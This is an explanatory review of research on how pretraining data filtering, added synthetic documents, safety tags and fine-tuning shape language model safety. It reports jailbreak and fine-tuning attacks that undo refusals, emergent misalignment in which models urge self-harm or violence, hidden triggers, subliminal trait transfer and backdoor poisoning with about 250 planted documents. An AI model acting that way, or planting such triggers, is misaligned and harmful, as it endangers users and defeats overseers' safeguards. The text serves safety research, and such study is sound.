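Filtering out text on a dangerous subject usually leaves a model knowing less about it. Filtering out offensive or harmful text has a less predictable effect on what a model refuses and how it tends to behave. In some experiments, models trained on cleaner text were harder to make safe afterward, or lost their safety training more easily. Adding new text about good behavior has worked better, at least in small models.

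### Toxic text in the training data

Filtering out toxic text makes a model less offensive straight after pretraining. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports tests of toxicity filters on the Pile, a large public dataset. A filter that removed about 9% of the data lowered toxic output by about 18%, averaged over three measures. It also made the model about 1% worse at recognizing toxic text.

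However, most people use a model only after further training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how toxic pretraining text affects a model that developers later try to make polite. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text, about 20 billion tokens, and added text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan text ranged from zero to 25% of the data.

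They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. One was a prompt asking for respectful answers. Another was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better of two answers. A third was steering, which finds directions in the model's activations that distinguish toxic text from other text, then shifts the activations away from the toxic direction as the model writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts (RTP).

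| Treatment | Toxigen, no forum text | Toxigen, 10% forum text | RTP, no forum text | RTP, 10% forum text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Forum text made the model more toxic before treatment, but after every treatment, the model trained on it was less toxic than the one trained without it. The difference was about two points with ordinary fine-tuning and 11 to 17 points with DPO. The benefit began to shrink above 10% to 15% forum text.

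The results for strong steering look better than they are, because steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, and this effect was larger for the model trained on forum text. A fairer comparison is between medium steering of that model and strong steering of the clean one, since their losses on ordinary text were almost equal (2.85 and 2.88). The model trained on forum text still scored much lower on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly higher on RTP (14.3 against 13.3). The DPO results don't have this problem, because the two models' losses differed by only 0.02.

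Forum text also did little to protect against deliberate attacks. In tests by Li and colleagues, GCG, which adds an optimized string of characters to a request, succeeded about 80% of the time against both models. With strong steering, the rate was 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the model trained with forum text. The test used 200 requests, so that difference could be due to chance.

The experiment also lacks a control for variety. Adding the forum text increased the total amount of training text and made it more informal. Training another model with the same amount of harmless forum text instead would show whether the toxicity itself mattered.

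### Training only on the safest text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested filtering on refusals. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on educational web pages, math, code and other text. Classifiers rated the web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), and the researchers tried several ways of handling everything above 0:

- They had a language model rewrite text rated 1 to 3 so that it explained the risks or history of the subject. For example, a web page of photographs of lynchings became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened.
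- They turned text rated 4 or 5 into conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and gets a polite refusal with a reason.
- They turned those refusals into "moral education", articles explaining why the behavior is wrong.

After pretraining, every model went through the same chat and safety fine-tuning, and then refused nearly all harmful requests. The differences appeared only when the researchers fine-tuned the models again, on the math problems in GSM8K. The attack success rates after this step were:

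| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All the text, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Text rated 0, plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

A five-point rise between two models is weak evidence that filtering does harm, but better evidence that it doesn't help much. If filtering had worked as well here as the biology filters did on dangerous knowledge, the rate should have dropped sharply. By comparison, the new text lowered the rate by nearly 24 points.

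Maini and colleagues reduced the rate to about 8% by also inserting a warning tag at random points in harmful text during pretraining. When the finished model writes an answer, a search method called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations and repeatedly discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. Introducing the tag only in fine-tuning gave a rate of about 30%.

### When to introduce the new text

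Much the same team then varied when these changes began. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), Sam, Goyal and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. One model got rewritten text and refusals from the start. Others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining, then got these too, and one trained on safe text throughout. The team ran the experiment with and without the warning tags.

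With ordinary text generation, the models that started getting the new text 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were the safest before fine-tuning. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe. After fine-tuning on math, starting at 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the warning tag meant.

An earlier start also means more safety text in total, so the experiment doesn't fully separate timing from quantity. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety text didn't consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing matters too. But the differences between a 20% and a 60% start may partly reflect chance variation between pretraining runs. The poor result for safe-only training doesn't independently confirm the earlier one, since both studies used the same data sources and model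 design.

The new text had little downside. Average scores on seven ability tests ranged from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the model trained on the new text from the start scored highest. That model also refused slightly fewer harmless requests than most of the others under ordinary generation, though slightly more with SafeBeam.

### Does a model need to recognize harm to avoid it?

Li, Chen and colleagues, like Maini and colleagues, explain their results by saying that a model must learn what harmful text looks like in order to avoid producing it. If toxic text is rare in the training data, the model may represent toxicity with the same internal directions it uses for other things. Suppose the direction for toxicity overlaps with the one for medical language, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. Pushing the model one unit away from toxicity then also pushes it 0.8 units away from medical language. With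 more toxic examples, the overlap might fall to 0.4, and the same push would move the model only 0.4 units away from medical language.

In a toy model with a four-dimensional internal state, Li, Chen and colleagues found that the overlap for a rare kind of data fell as they added more of it. In the larger models, they trained simple classifiers on the activations of each attention head, a component that carries information between words. The classifiers recognized toxic text better when the model had trained on forum text. The average improvement was only about one percentage point, but more heads yielded very accurate classifiers, and steering uses those heads.

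This explains the steering results fairly well, because steering relies on distinguishing toxic text from other text. It is less convincing for refusals. All of Maini and colleagues' models were trained on harmful requests during safety fine-tuning and learned to refuse them. The model trained only on safe text therefore learned to refuse them too, but it lost more of that training when it was later trained on math.

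In a more direct test, the timing study by Sam and colleagues measured how well a simple classifier could separate safe from unsafe text using each model's activations. The classifier worked best on models trained with the new text and tags from the start. Those models were the safest with SafeBeam, which uses the model's own representation of harmfulness to choose its words, but not with ordinary generation. The ability to distinguish harmful text seems to make a model safer mainly when that ability guides what it writes.

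The rewritten text might also have helped simply by setting an example. It presented harmful subjects in a disapproving tone, and the refusals and moral lessons demonstrated the desired conduct directly. None of the models got the moral lessons without the rewritten text, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from exposure to harmful subjects and how much from example.

### Why filtering works better for knowledge

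O'Brien and colleagues, whose filter kept biology knowledge out of their own models, also tested models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that the filtered versions didn't consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering does less for conduct than for knowledge because models acquire the two differently.

Filtering can remove scientific knowledge more easily than harmful conduct, because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. A model that has never read how a particular virus enters a cell can't easily work it out from unrelated text. But insulting someone or going along with a harmful request doesn't take precise knowledge. A model can learn to follow instructions from ordinary questions and answers, and nothing in those examples limits the habit to harmless requests. To prevent the model from learning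 that habit, a filter would have to remove almost everything that makes it useful.

O'Brien and colleagues offer this as speculation, but a later experiment fits it well. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built MedSafetyWorld, an artificial medical world with invented links between drugs and outcomes. A sentence such as "drug B leads to heart failure" counts as harmless, because patients need to know about side effects. The reverse, telling someone who wants to cause heart failure to use drug B, counts as harmful.

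They trained models with 135 million parameters on different versions of this data and then taught them to refuse harmful questions. All the models refused when asked directly. The researchers then tried two attacks. In one, they supplied the first word of an answer for the model to continue, and in the other, they fine-tuned the model on harmless data.

| Change to the pretraining data | Success of supplied first word | Success after harmless fine-tuning |
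|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful statements rewritten with warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All mentions of harmful outcomes removed | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |

When the filter removed only the harmful statements, the model could still learn from the drugs' side effects which one would cause heart failure. Removing all mention of harmful outcomes took away that knowledge and stopped the attacks from working, but it also lowered accuracy on harmless questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. As O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis would predict, the filter worked only when it removed the facts themselves, not just their harmful use.

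Rewriting did worse than removal here but better in *Safety Pretraining*. This is probably because the model still learns what drug B does from a warning about it. In a world this small, an attacker needs only that fact. Most requests in ordinary safety tests don't depend on a single fact, so rewritten text that shows a careful attitude may do more good than harm.

The theory for classifiers is consistent with these results but doesn't predict them. It explains why removing an example can have a lasting effect. Whether removal has the intended effect depends on how the model generalizes from the remaining text, which usually still includes a lot that is relevant to conduct.

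### Documents about well-behaved AI

Web text contains many stories of AIs that deceive or attack people. A language model trained on these stories might behave like the AIs in them when a developer tells it that it is an AI assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI.

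The researchers trained four models, the first on ordinary text. For the second, they used a list of terms to remove most discussion of AI, about 9% of the documents. For the third and fourth, they kept the ordinary text and added documents written by language models, which made up about 1% of the total. The documents added for the third model described AIs that behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and those for the fourth described AIs that behaved well. The added documents took forms such as news articles, research papers and science fiction.

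Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions, to measure disposition. In one, an AI designs its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The misalignment score is how often the model chooses the bad action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt with the options in both orders. The table covers the 2,671 scenarios the researchers also used to write the synthetic documents. The "HHH prompt" is an instruction telling the model that it is a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

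| Pretraining data | Before fine-tuning | After post-training | After post-training, with HHH prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |

Post-training, which consisted of about 4 billion tokens of fine-tuning on conversations followed by DPO, reduced the advantage of the documents about well-behaved AI from 36 points to between 22 and 24. The documents' effect also extended to 1,503 scenarios from a textbook for which the researchers had written no documents. Before fine-tuning, the score on these scenarios was 39.6% with ordinary text and 5.9% with the added documents.

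Filtering helped, but less than adding documents, and doing both was only slightly better than adding documents alone. After post-training with the HHH prompt, the score was 7.3% for doing both and 9.3% for adding documents alone.

The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI ended up with a lower score than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior made that behavior easier to correct in post-training, much as Li, Chen and colleagues found with forum text. But when they added similar documents only in the last 1% of pretraining, the score was 73.5% before fine-tuning and still 42.6% after post-training with the HHH prompt. Exposure to bad examples therefore doesn't always help, and whether it does may depend on how much other training follows.

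Good examples worked well even when they were added only in the last 1% of pretraining. Training on 500 million tokens of them at that stage lowered the score to 0.9%, and the score was 9.4% after post-training with the HHH prompt. A developer could therefore train an existing model on such documents without pretraining it again.

### How much the scores mean

A model that picks answers at random would score 50% on these scenarios. The ordinary model scored close to that, at 44.7%, and also had the strongest tendency to favor one answer position regardless of content. Its score probably reflects the lack of a clear preference more than a preference for bad behavior. The added documents did give the model a preference for the good option, but "from 45% to 9%" makes it sound as if the model had preferred the bad one before.

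The documents also closely resembled the test. The researchers generated an average of about 2,800 documents on well-behaved AI for each scenario. The textbook scenarios were new but covered the same kinds of risk, such as deception and seeking power. Scores improved much less when the researchers instead added fiction with friendly AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a loyal AI companion. The effect therefore seems fairly narrow.

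Developers can also reach low scores without adding these documents. OLMo 2 7B, a public model of about the same size trained without them, scored 7.7% with the HHH prompt, slightly better than the model trained with documents about well-behaved AI. The training recipes also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the documents are useless.

Adding documents about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining lowered average accuracy on seven ability tests to 45%, compared with 49% for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues trained only one model on each dataset, so part of this drop may be due to chance.

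After training on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, all the models still scored close to where they had at the end of post-training. But the added documents did not protect against emergent misalignment. All four models became broadly harmful when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

### Adding documents is not reweighting

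Tice and colleagues wrote about 5 billion tokens of new documents for pretraining, a method they call "upsampling" although it didn't repeat or upweight documents already in the data. Reweighting in the strict sense could not have done this because, as the mixture formula for pretraining shows, weights can't supply a continuation that never occurs in a given context. Detailed accounts of an AI deciding not to deceive its developers are rare on the web. If a dataset had only ten of them, giving each a weight of 1,000 would mostly lead the model to memorize them.

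The same distinction applies to the other experiments. The refusals and moral lessons in *Safety Pretraining* were new text, even though harmful web pages inspired them. Li, Chen and colleagues used existing forum posts, but they varied the number of posts the model saw, not the weight of each post. The closest thing to reweighting was a side effect of Tice and colleagues' filter. They replaced the text they had removed by sampling more from the rest, so the model saw the remaining text about 10% more often on average.

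None of these experiments kept all the documents and changed only their weights. They are evidence about filtering and adding new text, but they don't show whether reweighting existing text in pretraining can change a model's conduct.

### A small amount of conflicting fine-tuning

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how well the effect of such documents holds up in models with up to 110 billion parameters. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They trained the largest model on 190 million tokens of documents about a fictional shipping world, in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading runs under a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the crew the charter required was also the cheapest.

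In new cases where the charter called for a crew other than the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning after replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. This time the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. The effect was weaker in the reverse experiment. A model trained on documents about maximizing profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, which fell to 46% after similar fine-tuning in favor of the charter.

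The 164 examples could outweigh so much text because they were the only fine-tuning examples that distinguished between the two rules. The other 98% fit either rule equally well, so they did nothing to keep the model following the charter. Similarly, when an overparameterized classifier has several perfect fits, a handful of additional examples can rule out all but one.

The model that now mostly ignored the charter still described and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. *Alignment Pretraining* tests a model by asking it to choose between two described actions. A model might likewise keep choosing the right option on such a test after its behavior in real tasks has changed.

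Documents also did little to improve compliance with rules that fine-tuning left out. Baines and colleagues demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules in fine-tuning. The largest model followed the other two 53% of the time with midtraining on the charter and 19% without it. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The improvement was smaller still when general descriptions replaced the documents that showed dispatchers applying those two rules.

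The effect also depended on the fine-tuning method. In another model, the documents raised the rate of following the charter by 34% after ordinary fine-tuning but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, is now a standard part of training leading models, but Tice and colleagues didn't include it.

Results from AI companies also differ. As Baines and colleagues recount, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that training on documents about the company's principles for its model improved the model's behavior in new agent tasks, and that the improvement could last through reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during reasoning training, and saw no clear benefit in more realistic tests. Differences in the documents, the amount of later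 training and the tests could explain the disagreement. Baines and colleagues' results come mostly from a simple invented setting with one training run per condition. They used published methods and expect companies to have better ones.

### Safety judgments inside the text

Li, Tang and colleagues tried a different kind of addition, which they call Safety Reflection Pretraining. They split each pretraining document into passages of up to about 100 words, label each passage with a small classifier, and insert the label right after the passage. A recipe would get the label "safe", while a passage encouraging violence would get "unsafe" and the type of harm, followed by a marker that ends the document. A model trained on such text learns to label what it has just written and to stop if the label is "unsafe".

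Reflections differ from the warning tags in *Safety Pretraining*, which appear at random points in harmful text and may come before the part they refer to. Those tags also need SafeBeam to work, whereas a model trained with reflections writes the verdicts itself during ordinary generation.

The researchers trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, one with reflections added and one without. They then fine-tuned both on Tulu 3, adding reflections to the answers only for the model pretrained with them. That model was more resistant to GCG attacks and to attacks that begin its answer with words such as "Sure, here is". Such an opening gets past a refusal that depends on the first few words, but the model trained with reflections still evaluates the text that follows.

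The model trained on reflections in both pretraining and fine-tuning identified 91.2% of unsafe answers, compared with 80.4% for a model that got them only in fine-tuning. It also raised more false alarms, and 94.9% of its "unsafe" verdicts were correct, compared with 97.8% for the other model. It was less likely to stop giving verdicts when under attack. Reflections in pretraining improved resistance to attacks in models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, but the recognition scores of models with reflections only in fine-tuning improved quickly with size. Much larger models might therefore need reflections in only part of their pretraining data.

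In MedSafetyWorld, reflections worked much better than only removing the harmful statements. The attack success rate was 7.6% when the attacker supplied the first word and 2.2% after harmless fine-tuning. Accuracy on harmless questions stayed at 75%. The model contained the information needed to answer harmful questions but usually did not give the answers.

The method's effect also seemed to last through fine-tuning in the larger experiment. After the researchers fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter model on math, none of the harmful requests succeeded, and after fine-tuning on openly harmful examples, 7% did. The rate after harmful fine-tuning was above 75% for both the model without reflections and the one from *Safety Pretraining*.

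These results depend on the developer controlling both the fine-tuning and how people use the model. The researchers mixed about 30 of their own fine-tuning examples into each customer's data and started every reply with the marker that opens a safety judgment. Someone who downloads the model can skip both steps. Without them, the attack success rate was 20.75% after math fine-tuning and 79.5% after fine-tuning on harmful examples.

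## Training effects that content filters miss

Content filters screen training examples by what they contain. They can fail when examples that look harmless change a model's behavior, or when very few bad examples are enough to change it.

### Insecure code and broad misbehavior

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The users had not asked for security flaws, and the answers did not mention them. Afterward, the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, mention answers that told users to electrocute themselves or suggested violence as a way to make money quickly.

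Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned in the original tests.

A filter that checks only the answers can't distinguish the teaching dataset from the harmful one, because the answers are the same. If the filter also checks the requests, it might flag the wrong dataset, since only the teaching dataset's requests openly ask for vulnerable code.

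A security scanner could find the flaws in the code, but in other datasets no single example contains anything for a filter to detect. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 answers shared an unusual format. When the researchers asked the model its name in that format, 31% of its replies contained "Hitler", and it also gave misaligned answers to 11% of other questions.

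### How often it happens

The original rate for GPT-4o was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that it was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked four models the same eight questions and had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers:

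| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Secure code also lowered the score of Qwen3 by 11 points, so some of its decline came from fine-tuning in general.

Smaller models seem less likely to become misaligned after training on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models on 240 unfinished sentences, with two training runs per model. Only the two largest chat models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned in both runs. Given an unfinished sentence about what to do after a betrayal, the larger one wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but wrote about threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

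Bad advice affects small models more than insecure code does. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on four harmful datasets. The model gave misaligned answers to general questions 4% of the time after training on insecure code, but 20% to 26% of the time after training on bad medical, legal or security advice.

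These rates are hard to compare across studies because they depend on the questions, the judge and the cutoff for calling an answer misaligned. Domingues and colleagues also found that two models with nearly the same overall rate can misbehave in very different ways.

The misbehavior tends to appear late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein could stop training before it appeared and still keep at least 90% of the skill the model was learning. But early stopping may only hide the problem in some models. When given prompts designed to provoke bad behavior, their early-stopped Qwen3 model behaved about as badly as the fully trained one.

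### Competing explanations

The 6,000 training examples don't determine how the model should behave outside programming. A model that writes insecure code but is otherwise helpful fits them, and so does a model that is harmful in general. As with the classifiers, the result depends on which one training favors. Soligo and colleagues (2026), cited by Kaczér and colleagues, found that becoming harmful in general takes smaller parameter changes than becoming harmful only on the narrow task.

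In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) proposed that the model takes on a character it learned in pretraining. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into simpler features, and found one that was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. On this account, fine-tuning on bad code strengthens the feature because such a character would be more likely to write it, and the model also picks up the character's other habits.

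Costa and Vicente suggest that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to play distinct characters. When GPT-4o answered a questionnaire on moral values in 100 roles, 19% of its answers were at either end of the scale. The share rose to 73% after training on insecure code and to 48% after training on secure code, so only part of the change is specific to harmful data.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) disputes the idea of a general switch to an evil character. Li, Dai and colleagues measured how close 822 test prompts were to the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. This figure uses the best layer for each model, but many other layers showed the same pattern. Models that had only been told to act evil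 did not.

The format of the training data also affected misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, keeping the content the same. The rate of misaligned answers was about half as high on average when the training data was in code format. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) reports that a model's activations before fine-tuning can be used to predict how aligned its answers will be afterward.

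Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unresolved, because each explanation rests on different models, data and training methods. In all of the explanations, though, the effect of an example depends on what the model has already learned, which a filter can't determine from the example alone.

### Tracing the damage with gradients

Gradient scores take the model into account. Reddy and colleagues, who used such scores to build SafeTulu, tested whether the scores could distinguish 6,000 insecure-code examples from 6,000 secure ones. They collected harmful answers that a misaligned model had given to questions unrelated to code. They then scored each code example by the average similarity between its gradient and the gradients of those answers.

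The AUC (area under the curve) used to measure the result is the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. Suppose two insecure examples score 0.9 and 0.4, and two secure ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The insecure example scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

The AUC was 0.865 for a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters but only 0.604 for a Qwen model with 32 billion. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, a filter that caught 90% of the insecure examples would also remove about 39% of the secure ones with the Mistral scores and about 82% with the Qwen scores. Either way, the filter would still miss 600 insecure examples.

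The scores were also close to useless when computed with the original models, before the damage had occurred. The AUC was 0.431 for Mistral and 0.552 for Qwen. The method therefore looks more useful for investigating a model that is already damaged than for screening data in advance.

Gradient-based scores can also rank examples in the wrong order. When Reddy and colleagues used the misaligned Qwen model to compare secure and insecure code with Mistral's harmful answers, the AUC was 0.247, which means that secure code scored higher than insecure code in about three quarters of pairs. A filter based on those scores would have removed mostly the wrong examples. In the reverse test, where Mistral computed the gradients of Qwen's answers, the AUC was still 0.832.

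### Diluting the bad examples

If a developer can't find the bad examples, adding good ones might outweigh them. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in datasets of 6,000 answers. GPT-4o became misaligned when at least 25% of the health advice was wrong, or at least 75% of the code was insecure. A feature inside the model linked to bad characters had already become more active when 5% of the answers were incorrect, although the model still passed the misalignment test. Monitoring such features might give an earlier warning than testing answers.

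Wang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning the misaligned model on only about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%.

Kaczér and colleagues added ordinary helpful conversations to the harmful training data, equal to 5% of its size. Randomly chosen conversations reduced the misalignment of Qwen2.5 7B by an average of 87% across four datasets. The reduction was 94% when they chose conversations whose answers an aligned model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did. They left out refusals because these had made the model's answers less coherent. The model still wrote insecure code as often as it did without the added conversations, so they limited only how far the bad behavior spread. Each result comes from a single training run.

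Dilution may hide the problem instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary conversations and asked the usual eight questions. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. They then added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which resembled the training data:

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, with coding instruction | GPT-4.1, with coding instruction |
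|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

We would expect this from the mixture formula for pretraining. Adding ordinary conversations changes the best prediction in ordinary contexts, but has little effect where the prompt shows that the text comes from the harmful source. Further training on good data helped more. After 10,000 ordinary conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only 0.41% of questions with the coding instruction, still about ten times the rate without it.

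A topic, as well as a format, can trigger misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

The teaching dataset was also less safe than it had seemed. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when told the question was for a class, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o models. A harmless context in the training data can therefore prevent misaligned answers in most situations but trigger them in others.

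### Traits passed on through numbers

In emergent misalignment, someone who understood the examples could usually say what was wrong with them. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, there may be nothing wrong to find. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Take a chat model and give it an instruction such as "You love cats". This is the teacher.
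2. Ask the teacher to do something unrelated, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.
3. Filter out any answer that refers to the trait.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. Ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The student model picks cats more often, although it was trained only on number sequences such as "845, 778, 982". *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect appeared in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 7B. Schreiber and Goldstein, describing work by Cloud and colleagues, note that misalignment can spread in the same way. This matters to developers who use one model to write training data for another.

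### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random parameters. They also gave a theoretical reason, which is easiest to see when the loss is squared error and the teacher has changed only slightly.

Suppose that the teacher and student start from the same parameters, and that the teacher's then change by a small amount d. Let J(x) list how sensitive the output on input x is to each parameter. On that input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about J(x)·d. One training step toward the teacher's output changes the student's parameters by

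η · (J(x)·d) · J(x)

The dot product of this step with d measures how far the step goes in the teacher's direction. It equals η · (J(x)·d)², which can't be negative. Copying the teacher on any input, even one unrelated to the trait, therefore moves the student toward the teacher along d or leaves its position along d unchanged.

For example, a model might have two parameters, a and b, that both start at zero. Its output on number prompts is a + b, and its preference for cats is a. Raising the teacher's a to 1 raises both its preference for cats and its output on number prompts to 1. A student that starts at zero and learns to copy this output ends at a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, so it also gains a preference for cats, even though it never saw a question about them.

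The same parameters may do different things in a model with a different initialization. If the student's output on number prompts were b − a, training it to match the teacher would move it to a = −0.5 and b = 0.5, which would reduce its preference for cats.

Traits transfer much more strongly when the teacher and student models share a starting point, but this isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave small teacher models a preference for an animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated, and compared them with controls trained on numbers from unbiased models. The table shows how often a student preferred the animal more than every control did, and the typical increase in the animal's probability in those cases.

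| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase in those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different start and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different start and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

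Every row had far more such students than chance would produce. Transfer between different models may be easier with ordinary text than with numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which this transfer occurred when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects.

### Can anything detect or block the signal?

Researchers disagree about what carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes evidence that the transfer depends on a few "divergence tokens", places where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. Leaving these tokens out of the loss mostly stopped the transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the answers destroyed the signal.

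Tang and colleagues got a different result when they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained, but in OLMo only 5% to 36% did. Shuffling may therefore be an unreliable defense.

The training method may matter as well. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. But Tang and colleagues also observed it when they trained all of a model's parameters.

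Another approach is to inspect the student. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* introduces a method that identifies the acquired trait from the parameters LoRA added, without access to the training data. A developer could also record which model wrote each example and, even when the text looks harmless, avoid training a model on the output of a close relative that might have unwanted traits.

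### The number of planted documents

Even a filter that recognizes bad text may miss enough of it to change a model's behavior. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in training data to teach models a hidden behavior, such as writing gibberish whenever a certain phrase appears. They found that 250 documents were enough for every model they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not.

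The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't weaken the effect of the planted documents. These documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The mixture formula suggests why. If the phrase appears only in planted documents, no amount of clean text provides a competing continuation. The best prediction after the phrase is then the same for any positive weight on the planted documents.

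For a filter, this means that the number of documents it misses can matter more than the percentage it catches. Suppose that 0.1% of a dataset consists of documents that all teach the same hidden behavior, and that a filter catches 99% of them:

| Documents in the dataset | Planted documents | Left after filtering | Catch rate needed to leave only 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10,000 | 100 | 99% |
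| 100 million | 100,000 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 billion | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 99.99% |

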